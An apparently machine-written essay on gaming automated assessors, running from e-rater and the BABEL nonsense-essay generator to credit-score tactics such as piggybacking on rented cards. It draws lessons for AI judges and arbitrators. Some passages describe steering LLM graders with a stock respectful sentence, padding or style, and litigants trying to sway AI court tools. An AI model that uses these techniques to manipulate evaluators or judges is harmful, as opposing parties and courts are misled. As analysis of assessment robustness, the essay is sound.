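# How earlier automated assessment systems were gamed, and what that implies for AI judges

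## What counts as gaming an assessment, and what an AI judge is

Gaming an assessment means raising one's score without improving what the assessor wants to measure. Students did this to human examiners long before anyone automated marking. People have since done it to many of the systems that grade, rank or classify them, including essay scorers, credit scores, search engines and questionnaires about risk or need. AI systems now help decide legal disputes. Some draft for a human judge, and others decide more or less alone. Parties to a lawsuit have at least as much reason to adapt to how they are assessed as students or borrowers do, and many already pay a professional to do it for them. It is therefore reasonable to look to the older systems for what may happen to AI judges, provided the two are alike in the ways that matter.

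### Books by the metre

Anyone who wants to look well read can buy books by length. *Books by the Metre*, a service from the Australian bookseller Berkelouw, supplies an "instant library" for private homes and can match the books by colour or binding. In America, a dealer who spoke to WNYC Studios, a public radio producer, sells law books by the foot to people who have just rented a law office with empty shelves. The dealer sees no use for such books any more except as decoration.

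Suppose a visitor looks at a host's bookshelves to judge whether the host is well read. Being well read is the construct, the quality an assessment is meant to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes constructs as abstractions that nobody can observe directly, so researchers infer them from something observable that they assume is related. Here the visitor uses the shelves as a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the construct. The shelves are quick to check and usually give the right answer, because people who read a lot tend to own a lot of books.

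A host who buys four metres of leather-bound books for show is gaming, because the proxy (the shelves) changes but the construct (how well read the host is) does not. If the host reads the books, that is improvement, because the construct changes too and the shelves reflect it accurately. A host might also have a friend explain which authors to put at eye level and what to say about them over dinner. This is coaching, which means instruction by another person on how to answer or present oneself to get a wanted result. Coaching leads to improvement if the host comes to understand a few novels, but not if the host only memorises three sentences.

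*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from research showing that children do better at school when their parents own more books. A school could use the number of books at home to pick students, and the prediction would be good until parents heard about it and bought "an attic full of unread books".

The law professors Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) argue in *The Algorithm Game* that anyone who wants to tell people apart on merit, need or risk has to use proxies. Even for drunk driving, which sounds like a plain matter of fact, the police measure alcohol in breath or blood as a proxy for impairment. The only way to avoid proxies is to stop discriminating between people and use a lottery or a queue. Human assessors rely on proxies too, sometimes by instinct and without being able to say which ones, though Bambauer and Zarsky expect people to apply them less rigidly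 than machines do. A human judge who trusts a calm witness, for example, is using calmness as a proxy for honesty. Comparing human and AI judges therefore means asking which proxies each one relies on, and how easily a party can find and change them.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two observations from the 1970s usually come up at this point, often in wordings their authors did not use.

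Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped estimate how much money people in Britain would hold at a given level of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping direct limits on lending and relying on interest rates instead. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. Goodhart noticed that similar relationships had failed in other countries, and that the worst failure nearly always involved whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

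Goodhart turned this into a half-joking remark in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies the paper as "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", which was published in 1976. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording, which says that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". According to *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary for researchers, the better-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article on British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her version is neater, but Goodhart's allows for exceptions and does not require anybody to cheat. By Goodhart's own account, much of the British breakdown came from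 banks competing for deposits under the new rules, which changed what the money figures meant.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed some "pessimistic laws" in a paper on social programmes, usually dated to 1976. Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The claim about damage to social processes goes beyond Goodhart. One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Where superiors judged departments by it, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more old burglaries, including some the burglar had probably not committed. This made the statistic worthless and also made criminal justice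 worse.

Neither law predicts which proxies will fail or how fast. Campbell called the evidence mostly anecdotal, and thought that some indicators, such as the census and the cost-of-living index, had held up fairly well. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, dispute the common claim that an algorithm must stay secret or people will game it. They argue that people can game decision-making algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, even when the operator discloses a good deal about how they work. An assessor who cites Goodhart's law as a reason for secrecy still has to show that the people being assessed can change the proxies without changing the construct.

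### Why the line is disputed

Gaming is easy to tell from improvement in the bookshelf example, but the distinction quickly gets harder. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, treat it as a question of cause and effect. In their example, a software company favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people better engineers, these applicants are improving. If good engineers merely happen to contribute, the applicants are gaming. They do the same work in both cases, and quite possibly neither they nor the company know which case they are in. Intuition is a poor guide here. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not raise productivity, though it sounds as if it would. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning;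 Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) gives paying off debt as an example of real improvement, because it raises a borrower's credit score and also makes the borrower more creditworthy.

A student who studies the marking rubric before an essay exam is in the same position as those applicants. The rubric rewards a clear thesis backed by evidence. Practising that may make the student a better writer, or may only produce an essay that opens with a sentence that looks like a thesis. Campbell described a case from Texarkana in which private contractors taught disadvantaged children and were paid according to the gains in the children's test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions that were going to be on the final test. Most people thought this was a scandal, though the contractors argued that the agreed goal had been a higher score on that test. Campbell noted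 that people still disagreed about whether it was acceptable to drill pupils on similar questions from other tests.

Part of the dispute is about whose purposes count. Hardt and colleagues define gaming as the use of methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules but give "an unintended advantage", which raises the question of whose intentions are meant. Miller and colleagues concede that the word usually carries a moral judgement made from the operator's side, and they point to other scholars who see gaming as a legitimate way for people to keep some control over the rules they are judged by. Bambauer and Zarsky accept that gaming can serve autonomy in this way, but they also note that it makes decisions less accurate, wastes effort, and favours whoever is more willing or able to do it. Gaming, in the sense of changing the proxy without changing the construct, may be honest or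 dishonest, and whether it is wrong is a separate question.

Litigation is the hardest case for this definition. An assessment of a lawsuit should measure the merits of the case, which are largely fixed before the lawyer arrives. An advocate can't change the terms of the contract or how fast the lorry was going. Since nothing an advocate does can improve the construct, the definition, read strictly, implies that every good lawyer is gaming the judge.

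Hardly anyone who works in a court would accept that, and rightly so. Judges hear both sides because a lawyer who finds the decisive clause, or a precedent the other side left out, helps the judge see merits that were already there. A more useful test for advocacy is whether the lawyer's work moves the decision closer to the merits or further from them. Finding the clause passes this test, but choosing a phrase because this particular judge falls for it, whatever the case, fails. A single brief can easily do both, so a definition is unlikely to settle the argument about where preparation ends.

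The legal scholar Suttle (2026) writes in *Judge Dread?* that a judge has to be open to persuasion, or there would be no point in hearing the parties, but should not be too easily persuaded. Suttle and the computer scientist David Lillis use "persuadability" to mean a judge's tendency to agree with some arguments or advocates regardless of the merits. A very persuadable judge favours whoever can afford the best advocate. People first made this complaint about human judges, and nobody has yet measured whether AI systems are worse.

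### What an AI judge is

An AI judge is an AI system that decides a legal dispute, or that drafts or recommends the decision a human then adopts. Most current ones are built on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. AI judges come in three forms, which differ mainly in how much work a human does after the system has finished.

The most common form is a tool that summarises or drafts for a human judge. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes Brazilian courts building their own generative systems for core judicial work, under pressure from one of the highest litigation rates in the world. Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who sat on the working group that prepared the national rules, so this is partly an insider's account. The rules sort uses by risk, forbidding some, such as predicting from personality traits whether someone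 will reoffend, and attaching safeguards to others. The tools work from electronic court records, which consist largely of the parties' filings. The judge can discard the draft, and a higher court can reverse the judge. The paper also describes Chinese software that finds similar cases and drafts judgments, and some Chinese regions offer "robojudges" as well.

England is at an earlier stage. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* reports that the Lord Chancellor, David Lammy, has announced AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. The government says they will do "research and case analysis", which presumably means reading the case papers and the law. Judges would remain free to ignore the assistants. Such an assistant counts as an AI judge only if its analysis comes with a recommended answer. Suttle told Legal Futures that a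 tool of this kind may not make decisions but does shape them, particularly when the judge is short of time.

American courts have been more cautious as institutions, and Ferrari and colleagues found mostly local pilots and experiments. Individual judges seem to be less cautious. Suttle cites research from Northwestern University suggesting that 60% of US judges use AI tools in their judicial work, though that figure doesn't measure how many use them in the reasoning behind their decisions.

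In the second form, the AI decides first and a human reviews the decision. The clearest current example is the AI arbitrator now offered by the American Arbitration Association. In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. An executive of the association, quoted by Suttle, says the point of the system is "to let the AI lead". The AI works from the parties' submissions, and a human's role is to "review and validate" the result, with the power to overrule it. After that, the losing side has little recourse, because US federal law lets a court set aside an arbitration award for reasons such as corruption or evident partiality, but not normally for being wrong. Much therefore depends on how carefully the human reviews the decision. Courts do sometimes intervene, and one in Quebec recently annulled an award that appeared to be largely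 the work of an AI.

The third form, a private AI arbitrator, has no human reviewer. *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) presents a system called Arbitrus as a complete arbitration service for a flat $10,000, compared with the $100,000 the paper gives for human arbitration. The parties argue their case in briefs and the system writes the opinion. Only a court could overrule it, on the same narrow grounds. Its makers ran it on 100 hypothetical scenarios and reported no hallucinations, no incomplete responses and two ungrounded sources. The paper is a sales pitch for their own product. Even if its figures are accurate, they cover only whether the opinions were complete and properly sourced, and don't measure how the system would cope with a party that set out to steer it.

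According to the same paper, Kieffaber had earlier imagined a legal system in which anyone could ask the machine in advance whether an act was legal and get the same answer it would later give as judge. Arbitrus does not offer advance answers, because its makers are unsure whether giving them to one side would count as partiality under federal law. If an AI judge did offer them, a party could learn the judge's proxies by asking.

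In all of these arrangements, the parties write much of the AI's input, and a few litigants have already tried to exploit this to influence the AI tools they expected a court to use.

### Questions to ask of each case

The same questions apply to assessors as different as an essay scorer, a credit bureau and a court. What was the assessor trying to measure, and what proxies did it use? Who learned the proxies, and how? Some operators publish them, while others keep them secret. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a weak protection because the information leaks and outsiders can often infer it from the results.

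Gaming also has to be easier than acquiring the real quality, or few people will bother to fake the proxy. People buy books by the metre to look well read because that is easier than reading them.

The last question is what defence followed and how well it worked. Bambauer and Zarsky list the usual defences: disclosing less, collecting more data, making the model more complicated, changing it often, and relying on features that people cannot easily alter. Each has drawbacks, some of which affect people who were never gaming anything. A visitor with doubts about the bookshelf can take down a book and ask the host about it. This is a better test than counting spines, but it is slower, it embarrasses honest hosts with bad memories, and a friend can coach the host for it.

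## Automated essay scoring and the nonsense essays that fooled it

Computers have marked essays since the 1960s, when the educational psychologist Ellis Batten Page developed the first program to do so. Page accepted that a computer could not judge writing directly, and in a 1966 article he coined the terms "trin" and "prox". A trin was an intrinsic quality that interested the examiner, such as a student's diction. A prox was something the computer could count that he hoped would approximate the trin. Students with better diction probably use rarer words, so the proportion of an essay's words that were not on a list of common words might serve as a prox for diction.

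Trin and prox are older names for the construct and the proxy. Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a leading critic of machine marking. His paper *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) quotes Page's definitions and argues that the field has not really progressed beyond them. He also uses the bookshelf comparison, with students who memorise long, rare words in place of hosts who buy books for show.

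### How e-rater produced a score

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) is the American organisation that runs the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and TOEFL, an English test. It has used a scoring engine called e-rater since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes the second version, which cut the number of features from more than 60 to ten.

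Four of the ten features are error rates, for grammar, usage, mechanics (such as punctuation) and style. Two more describe the essay's structure. Software trained on essays annotated by people divides the text into "discourse elements", such as a thesis statement, main points, supporting ideas and a conclusion. The organisation feature compares these elements with a standard five-paragraph essay, and the development feature is the average length of the elements. Two more features measure how rare and how long the essay's words are. The last two compare its vocabulary with that of essays at each score level, to see, for instance, whether it looks more like a typical 4 or a typical 6.

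To combine the features, e-rater expresses each one as a number of standard deviations above or below the average (z), multiplies it by a weight (w), adds up the results and rescales the total:

score = a + b × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

The constants a and b give the machine's scores the same average and spread as a human reader's. The weights usually come from regression, a statistical procedure that finds the weights that best predict human readers' scores on a sample of essays. Experts can also set them by hand. In the models that Attali and Burstein report, organisation and development generally had the largest weights. Nothing in the formula measures whether a sentence is true or means anything. The two features that compare vocabulary come closest to measuring content, and on average they made up 15% of the total.

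Two properties of this formula make it open to gaming. First, the score is a sum, so a surplus on one feature makes up for a shortage on another, and most features keep earning credit however extreme they become. Organisation is an exception, since a fourth main point earns nothing. Second, longer essays can score higher, although Attali and Burstein tried to prevent this. Development is itself a measure of length. The error features add one to every error count before dividing by the number of words, so a flawless essay has an error rate of 1 in 250 if it is 250 words long, and a better rate of 1 in 1,000 if it is 1,000 words long.

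In almost every group of ordinary essays that Attali and Burstein tested, e-rater agreed with a human reader at least as often as a second human reader did. They did not think this proved much, because a program that only counts words agrees with human readers almost as well, and nobody would call that a valid test of writing. Agreement on essays written in good faith also can't show how a scoring program will perform once writers know what it counts.

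### Experts try to fool it

ETS had already looked into that. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, invited people who knew about writing or language to trick the engine. The 27 writers included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for. Each then answered GRE questions with one essay meant to score higher than it deserved and another meant to score lower. Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer was attempting, marked the same essays.

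Powers and colleagues collected 63 essays. The writers expected e-rater to overrate 30 of them, and it overrated 26. It gave 20 of those at least one point too many on a six-point scale, including three that it overrated by three points or more. The writers had less success getting e-rater to score too low, managing it in 10 of 24 attempts. The two human readers came within a point of each other on 92% of the essays, but e-rater came within a point of the readers on only about 65%. The readers' scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other and around 0.4 with e-rater's.

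The most effective tricks were crude, such as repeating the same paragraphs several times or repeating a paragraph with a few key words changed and the sentences reordered. According to a booklet from the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), e-rater gave a 6 to some essays that simply repeated whole paragraphs or used key phrases from the question, while human readers scored them very low. E-rater also failed to penalize rambling and faulty logic if the sentences were complex and the vocabulary was relevant.

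These writers had inside information and no time limit, so the study shows what was possible, not what candidates were doing. ETS still took it seriously, and Powers and colleagues report that later versions of the engine flag this kind of repetition and send the essay straight to a human reader. ETS also added flags for essays that were off topic or an unusual length. These flags were an effective filter for answers that human readers score zero, and they added little work. When Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues evaluated the engine for the GRE, the flags caught 96% of the zero-score responses to one type of question and 93% for the other, and sent only about 1% and 3% of all essays for a second human reading.

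### The BABEL generator

Defenders of machine marking usually replied to such experiments that expert writers could fool the machines but students could not. Perelman decided to test this claim with a computer program, which would be less intelligent than any student. In 2014 he and three undergraduates from MIT and Harvard built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. It took them four weeks, meeting once a week.

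BABEL generates an essay of about 500 words from one to three keywords. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) traces its method to the Dada Engine, a program that produces random text from grammatical rules. BABEL fills well-formed sentence patterns with long, rare words loosely related to the keywords, and adds transitions and paragraph breaks. Perelman's team based the design largely on the features that Attali and Burstein had published, so the essays have the features the scoring formula rewards but no meaning. One essay that scored 6 includes the sentence "The reprimand should, in any case, be rapacious, abhorrent, and enthusiastic."

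ETS sold access to Score It Now, a practice website where anyone could answer GRE questions and have e-rater mark the essays. This let people rehearse, which means trying versions of a submission on the assessor, or on a copy of it, before submitting the best one. By Perelman's account, the team succeeded on the first try, so they hardly needed to rehearse. To get beyond 500 words, they generated two essays from the same keywords and shuffled the paragraphs together.

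The site returned scores for 38 BABEL essays. Sixteen got the top score of 6, and none scored below 4. Some also received comments praising "a clear and insightful position on the issue". Perelman's *BABEL Generator* lists the score and word count of every essay, and the essays sort as follows.

| Length of essay | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 words | 4 | 1 | 0 |
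| 600–949 words | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 950–999 words | 0 | 7 | 14 |

Fourteen of the sixteen top scores therefore went to essays of 950–999 words. The pattern is clear, but the longer essays also had more paragraphs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length. The site gave one other essay a zero without scoring it because, at 1,071 words, it was over the limit.

Three other engines, including a classroom version of Intellimetric, also gave the nonsense essays high scores. Attali and Burstein describe Intellimetric as using hundreds of undisclosed features, yet essays designed around e-rater's published list fooled it too. Secrecy failed here without the leaks that Hardt and colleagues expected to defeat it, probably because every engine that learns to imitate human scores ends up counting similar things. Perelman could not test Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor because the company refused access.

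### ETS's reply

Cahill and Flor worked at ETS, and their paper with Chodorow amounts to ETS's technical answer. They first confirmed the problem on a much larger scale, generating more than 100,000 BABEL essays for 100 questions from three high-stakes tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and raised no warning. A 2016 version, which had new features for coherence and grammar, was somewhat stricter, but they judged its scores to be still much higher than the essays deserved.

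They then built a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, to detect BABEL essays. It uses the same features as e-rater, but in a different way. E-rater gives credit for rare words without checking whether a real candidate would use so many. The vocabulary feature's values for BABEL essays and genuine essays did not overlap at all, so the exaggerated vocabulary that earned BABEL essays high scores also made them detectable. On 41,260 essays not used in training, the classifier separated BABEL essays from genuine ones with 100% accuracy.

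Cahill and colleagues ran their detector on 434,656 essays from real exams to check whether it would also flag honest candidates. They report in their abstract that it flagged 76 essays, but their breakdown by task adds up to 90, and 76 is the figure for one task alone. Even 90 is fewer than one essay in 4,800. Human readers had given all but one of the flagged essays a 1, a 0 or no score. ETS obtained a patent on the method in December 2023, with Cahill and colleagues named as the inventors.

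The perfect score, however, was only for telling one generator's output from genuine essays. Cahill and colleagues say that BABEL essays are probably easier to catch than essays that mix some nonsense with reasonable text. They also tried a more general measure, based on how closely the words in an essay relate in meaning. For four of the five tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays only reached the level of the least cohesive human ones. For the fifth, in which candidates summarise and compare two sources, the two groups overlapped considerably.

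ETS also had evidence about a trick that a candidate could really use. Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014), whose experiment Cahill and colleagues summarise, took real GRE essays and replaced up to 5% of the words with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the scores did not change. Perelman replied that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. The two sides' findings are compatible, since a few rare words have little effect on the score and an essay made almost entirely of them has a large one. Neither experiment covers the range in between, where a well-drilled candidate's essay would fall.

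The last part of the reply is that BABEL only beat a practice website. On the GRE itself, no essay depended on e-rater alone. ETS had a strong reason to automate scoring, since by its count test takers wrote more than 1.3 million GRE essays in 2012. But when it introduced e-rater on the GRE in 2008, it kept a human reader for every essay and used the machine as a check. If the two scores were within half a point, the human score stood. Otherwise, a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores. Ramineni and colleagues estimated that more than 40% of essays would still need that second reading, so the safeguard required a lot of extra human work. A BABEL essay would have got a 6 from e-rater and presumably a 1 or a 0 from the first reader, then gone to the second reader and failed.

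This defence depends on the human reader scoring the essay before the machine does. A judge who starts from an AI system's draft, or a reviewer who validates an AI arbitrator's decision, already knows the machine's answer.

ETS later gave e-rater a larger role. According to Perelman, ETS stated on its website by March 2020 that the final score was the average of the human and machine scores if they closely agreed. Under that rule, a candidate who impressed the machine but not the human reader could gain up to half the largest gap that counted as close agreement. By 2006, e-rater had also served as the second rater on the GMAT, the business school admissions test. Australia had planned to have computers mark the writing in its national school tests by 2020, but postponed this indefinitely after criticism from Perelman and others.

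### What students could copy

Perelman called the detector a solution in search of a problem, because no candidate can run BABEL in an exam hall. Cahill and colleagues agree that candidates can't do this. But candidates can learn BABEL's techniques. Perelman expected students to memorise long, unusual words and pad their sentences with redundant pairs of adjectives, and he expected the detector to miss essays written this way. He also pointed out that the detector did not change the scoring formula. The newer e-rater still gave a 5 to nearly all the BABEL essays on one English-language task.

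This is a good objection, but it is a prediction about students, and BABEL is not evidence for it. ETS's own records provide better evidence. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) compared human and machine scores by country and found that e-rater gave GRE essays from mainland China much higher scores than human readers did. The gap was 0.60 standard deviations on one of the two essays. They suggested that coaching schools that teach candidates to memorise large chunks of text might explain the gap. Human readers may mark such an essay down when they recognise the passage as slightly off topic, while e-rater gives the clean, well-organised prose a high score.

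They did not check the essays for memorised passages, at least in the part that Perelman quotes, so the explanation remains a guess. Perelman offers another explanation that doesn't depend on coaching, which is that ETS's software caught only about 40% of errors with "a" and "the" in one study, and this may help native speakers of Mandarin. The software is much better at spotting non-standard verb forms, which may be why it scored African American candidates lower than human readers did. Ramineni and colleagues found both scoring gaps, and because of them ETS chose to use e-rater on the GRE only as a check.

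The coaching trade reads ETS's research. TOEFL Resources' *A Few More e-rater Notes* quotes the passage about Chinese coaching schools to people preparing for the English test, and warns that the more memorised text they use, the more likely their essay is to be flagged as off topic. This warning helps candidates stay just below the threshold. Perelman argues that all this favours applicants who can afford a course, since poorer ones will believe ETS's public statement that the essay mainly tests critical thinking. That is plausible, though he does not measure it.

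ETS also changed the questions. In the revised GRE, candidates may see the same argument with different instructions, such as to examine its unstated assumptions or to say what evidence would strengthen it. The stated purpose was to discourage very general memorised answers. This seems a better defence than another detector, because a candidate who adapts a memorised passage to a specific instruction has to do some of the thinking the test is meant to measure.

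### Human readers and long essays

Automated scorers learned to favor length from the human scores they were trained on. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) found a correlation of 0.71 between human score and word count in 24,728 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10. A regression fitted to scores like these will give weight to any feature that correlates with length.

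Perelman has made the same complaint about human marking. NEPC's *No, Software Still Can't Grade Student Essays*, a commentary by the teacher Peter Greene, says that Perelman can predict an essay's score by looking at it from across a room. Some of the GRE data are consistent with this. E-rater rejected essays of more than 800 words until ETS noticed that many of them were good. Of those between 800 and 1,000 words, 35% on one type of question and 74% on the other had a score of 6. The essays dated from 2006 and 2007, before e-rater marked the GRE, so people had scored them.

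None of this proves that human readers are biased. Students who write well usually also write more in the time allowed, so a fair marker would give longer essays higher scores on average. Kucia and colleagues attribute the 0.71 correlation to a human tendency to confuse length with quality, but accurate judgement could also produce it. A direct test is to add words to an essay without adding anything else and see whether the score changes. The correlation also varies a great deal, and was only 0.18 in a set of essays by English learners, which readers scored separately for grammar, vocabulary and four other traits.

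Human readers, unlike e-rater, notice when an essay makes no sense. A tired reader may well reward two pages of sensible padding, but will not accept two pages about a rapacious reprimand. People are also good at noticing the same trick across many essays. Perelman cites a 1983 account of readers at Brooklyn College who found a whole batch of papers using "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph.

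### Language models as markers

Large language models respond to what a text means, and they have largely ended the crudest forms of this gaming. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a scorer built on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. It marks short answers about how to handle a difficult situation at work or college, on a scale from 1 to 5. They altered 545 real answers and scored them again. Pasting in a second copy of the answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82. In an earlier study by Ravindran and Choi, the same trick had raised scores by 0.93 on a six-point scale with a scorer built on an older kind of language model. In Walsh and Ivan's test, restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but left the average score almost unchanged, and going off topic lowered scores heavily.

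One addition did raise the average score, to 3.28. Walsh and Ivan ended every answer with the same stock sentence, which promised to approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational and non-judgmental manner. The effect is small, but the sentence is easy to memorise, and they did not test several such sentences together, which coached candidates would presumably try first. Whether this counts as gaming is debatable, because a respectful approach is part of what the test is meant to measure, and a candidate who writes the sentence may mean it.

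Walsh and Ivan work for the company that developed the scorer. The answers averaged 54 words, so their results may not carry over to full essays. Their design also still partly resembles Page's, because the language model judges whether an answer shows certain features and a regression turns those features into a score. The features are still proxies, though they are much closer to what the test is meant to measure than word length was.

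Evidence on essay length is mixed. Kucia and colleagues tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On the American school essays, scores from their best model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, had a correlation of 0.47 with length, against 0.71 for the human scores. They take this to mean that content had more influence on the model's scores. Part of the drop may instead reflect inconsistent marking, which weakens the correlation between scores and everything else, including length. On the essays by English learners, the model's scores had the higher correlation with length, at 0.33 against 0.18 for the human scores. The model dates from 2024 and is well behind the current best, and the study did not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

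*MMReview* (2025) had language models review scientific papers, and the models tended to score longer papers higher in a way that did not match human reviewers. This result does not show whether an AI judge would favour a brief with more arguments.

Style is a clearer weakness of LLM graders. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, 2026) used a set of 180 student responses in mathematics, programming and essay writing, with versions that contained grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing. Two models marked them under instructions meant to prevent bias. Marks for mathematics and programming hardly changed, but essay marks shifted significantly with every kind of change, by 0.64 to 4.25 standard deviations. Kucia and colleagues likewise found that their best model marked grammar about one point lower than human readers did on a five-point scale, though it came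 close to their marks for how well an essay held together.

The difference Jadhav found between subjects fits the older history. A wrong answer in mathematics is wrong however well the student writes, so style can have little effect on the mark. An essay has no answer to check, so the marker has to infer its quality from the same text the writer can polish.

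## Credit scores and the market for borrowed credit histories

Unlike an essay mark, a credit score can eventually be checked against whether the borrower repaid or fell behind. Lenders can use repayment records to test their predictions, and researchers can use the same records to see whether people who raised their scores in some unusual way were worse risks than they looked.

According to *Credit Scores* (2024), the Fair Isaac Corporation introduced the first credit score in 1958 and the FICO score, now the best known in the United States, in 1989. The FICO score ranks people by how likely they are to default, and a higher score means a lower risk. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) notes that the score often determines a borrower's interest rate, down payment and credit limit.

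### What the score counts

A credit score is meant to measure creditworthiness, or how likely someone is to repay. Its proxies all come from the person's credit report, a file that a credit bureau compiles from information lenders send in. Salary and occupation don't count, so a surgeon who has never borrowed has no score.

Fair Isaac publishes approximate weights for five factors. Payment history is the largest, at 35% of the score. The amount owed, particularly utilisation (the share of a borrower's available credit in use), makes up about 30%, according to Moneywise. *Rebuilding Credit By Being an Authorized Credit Card User*, a guide for customers from the mortgage broker Gustan Cho Associates, lists the length of the credit history at 15% and the mix of credit types at 10%. Applications for new credit account for the remaining 10%.

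The exact formula is secret, but US law entitles consumers to know the main factors affecting their score. People who can't get a mortgage should be able to find out why and do something about it. But a list of factors also shows which ones are easiest to change. A long record of punctual payments takes years to build, while utilisation, the share of available credit in use, can change overnight.

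Suppose a borrower has one credit card with a limit of $2,000, charges $1,200 to it every month and always pays the bill in full. Card issuers normally report the balance on the day they prepare the statement, so the credit report shows utilisation of 1,200 ÷ 2,000 = 60%. Gustan Cho Associates recommend staying under 30%. If the borrower pays $1,100 the day before the statement and the other $100 when the bill arrives, the report shows 100 ÷ 2,000 = 5%, although the borrower has spent and repaid the same amount. Lenders typically check the score when someone applies for a loan, so one well-timed payment before the application may be enough.

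This counts as gaming, although the new figure is arguably more accurate. 60% overstates how much someone who pays the full bill every month depends on credit. But a borrower who had carried $1,200 of debt for a year could get the same 5% on the report by borrowing $1,100 from a brother for a week, and then the figure would be misleading.

### Renting a stranger's card

The length of a credit history is harder to change because people can't backdate an account, but they can borrow someone else's history. A cardholder can name another person as an "authorised user", who may spend on the card but has no legal duty to pay the bill. Families have long used this to help teenagers and spouses build a record.

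In 2007 companies began to sell the same arrangement between strangers. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, describes how this "piggybacking" works. A borrower with a weak record pays a company between $1,000 and $2,000. The company finds someone who has a card with a long record of good payments and will rent it out for about $200 a month. That person asks the card issuer to add the borrower as an authorised user. The borrower receives neither the card nor the account number, so cannot spend anything. The issuer then reports the account's full history to the credit bureaus under both names, so a borrower who joined last week may appear to have years of perfect payments when applying for a mortgage.

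The cardholder takes some risk, because an authorised user who manages to get a card directly from the issuer can legally run up charges that the cardholder has to pay.

One rented account can improve several factors at once. If the borrower with the $2,000 limit joins a card opened in 1987 with a limit of $15,000 and a balance of $1, total utilisation falls from 60% to 1,201 ÷ 17,000, or about 7%. The borrower's oldest account also becomes decades older, and the payment history gains a long run of payments made by somebody else. This is gaming, because the borrower has temporarily improved these factors without becoming any more likely to repay a loan, and is at least $1,000 poorer.

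### The rule that protected wives and piggybackers alike

The simplest defence, leaving authorised-user accounts out of the score, would have conflicted with a rule meant to help married women.

In the early 1970s lenders often reported a couple's joint accounts to the bureaus in the husband's name alone, and women complained that this kept them from getting credit. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, and the Federal Reserve put it into effect through Regulation B. Since 1975 the regulation has required lenders to report an account for both the account holder and a spouse who is an authorised user. Lenders who use credit history must also consider the accounts on which an applicant is a spouse's authorised user, where that information is available. The Federal Reserve reasoned that some state laws made one spouse liable for the other's debts, and that a good payment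 record was often due as much to the user as to the account holder.

These duties cover only spouses. But lenders generally report all authorised users without indicating which ones are married to the account holder, and Regulation B allows this. A wife's entry therefore looks the same as that of a stranger who paid $1,500 to be added to the account, and a lender that wants to be sure it considers the wife's may have to consider the stranger's too. For this reason FICO traditionally gave authorised-user accounts the same weight as any others.

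Lenders could fix this by recording who is a spouse, but a company that builds scores can't require them to. The operator of an AI judge may face a similar limit. If parties have a right to file a certain kind of document and have the court consider it, the operator can't tell the system to ignore such documents just because some people abuse them.

### What a borrowed history is worth

Avery and colleagues set out to measure how much a borrower could gain by piggybacking. They used a random sample of about 300,000 TransUnion credit records from June 2003. An update from December 2004 showed who had since fallen behind on payments. The Social Security Administration supplied data such as race and sex, and a commercial data company supplied marital status. After removing files with too little information to score, they had 232,467 people.

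The researchers did not have access to the commercial formulas, so they used a scoring model that Federal Reserve staff had built by imitating the industry's methods. It predicts whether someone will be at least 90 days late on an account within 18 months. Scores run from 0 to 100 by rank, so a quarter of people score 25 or less. One point corresponds to roughly five FICO points.

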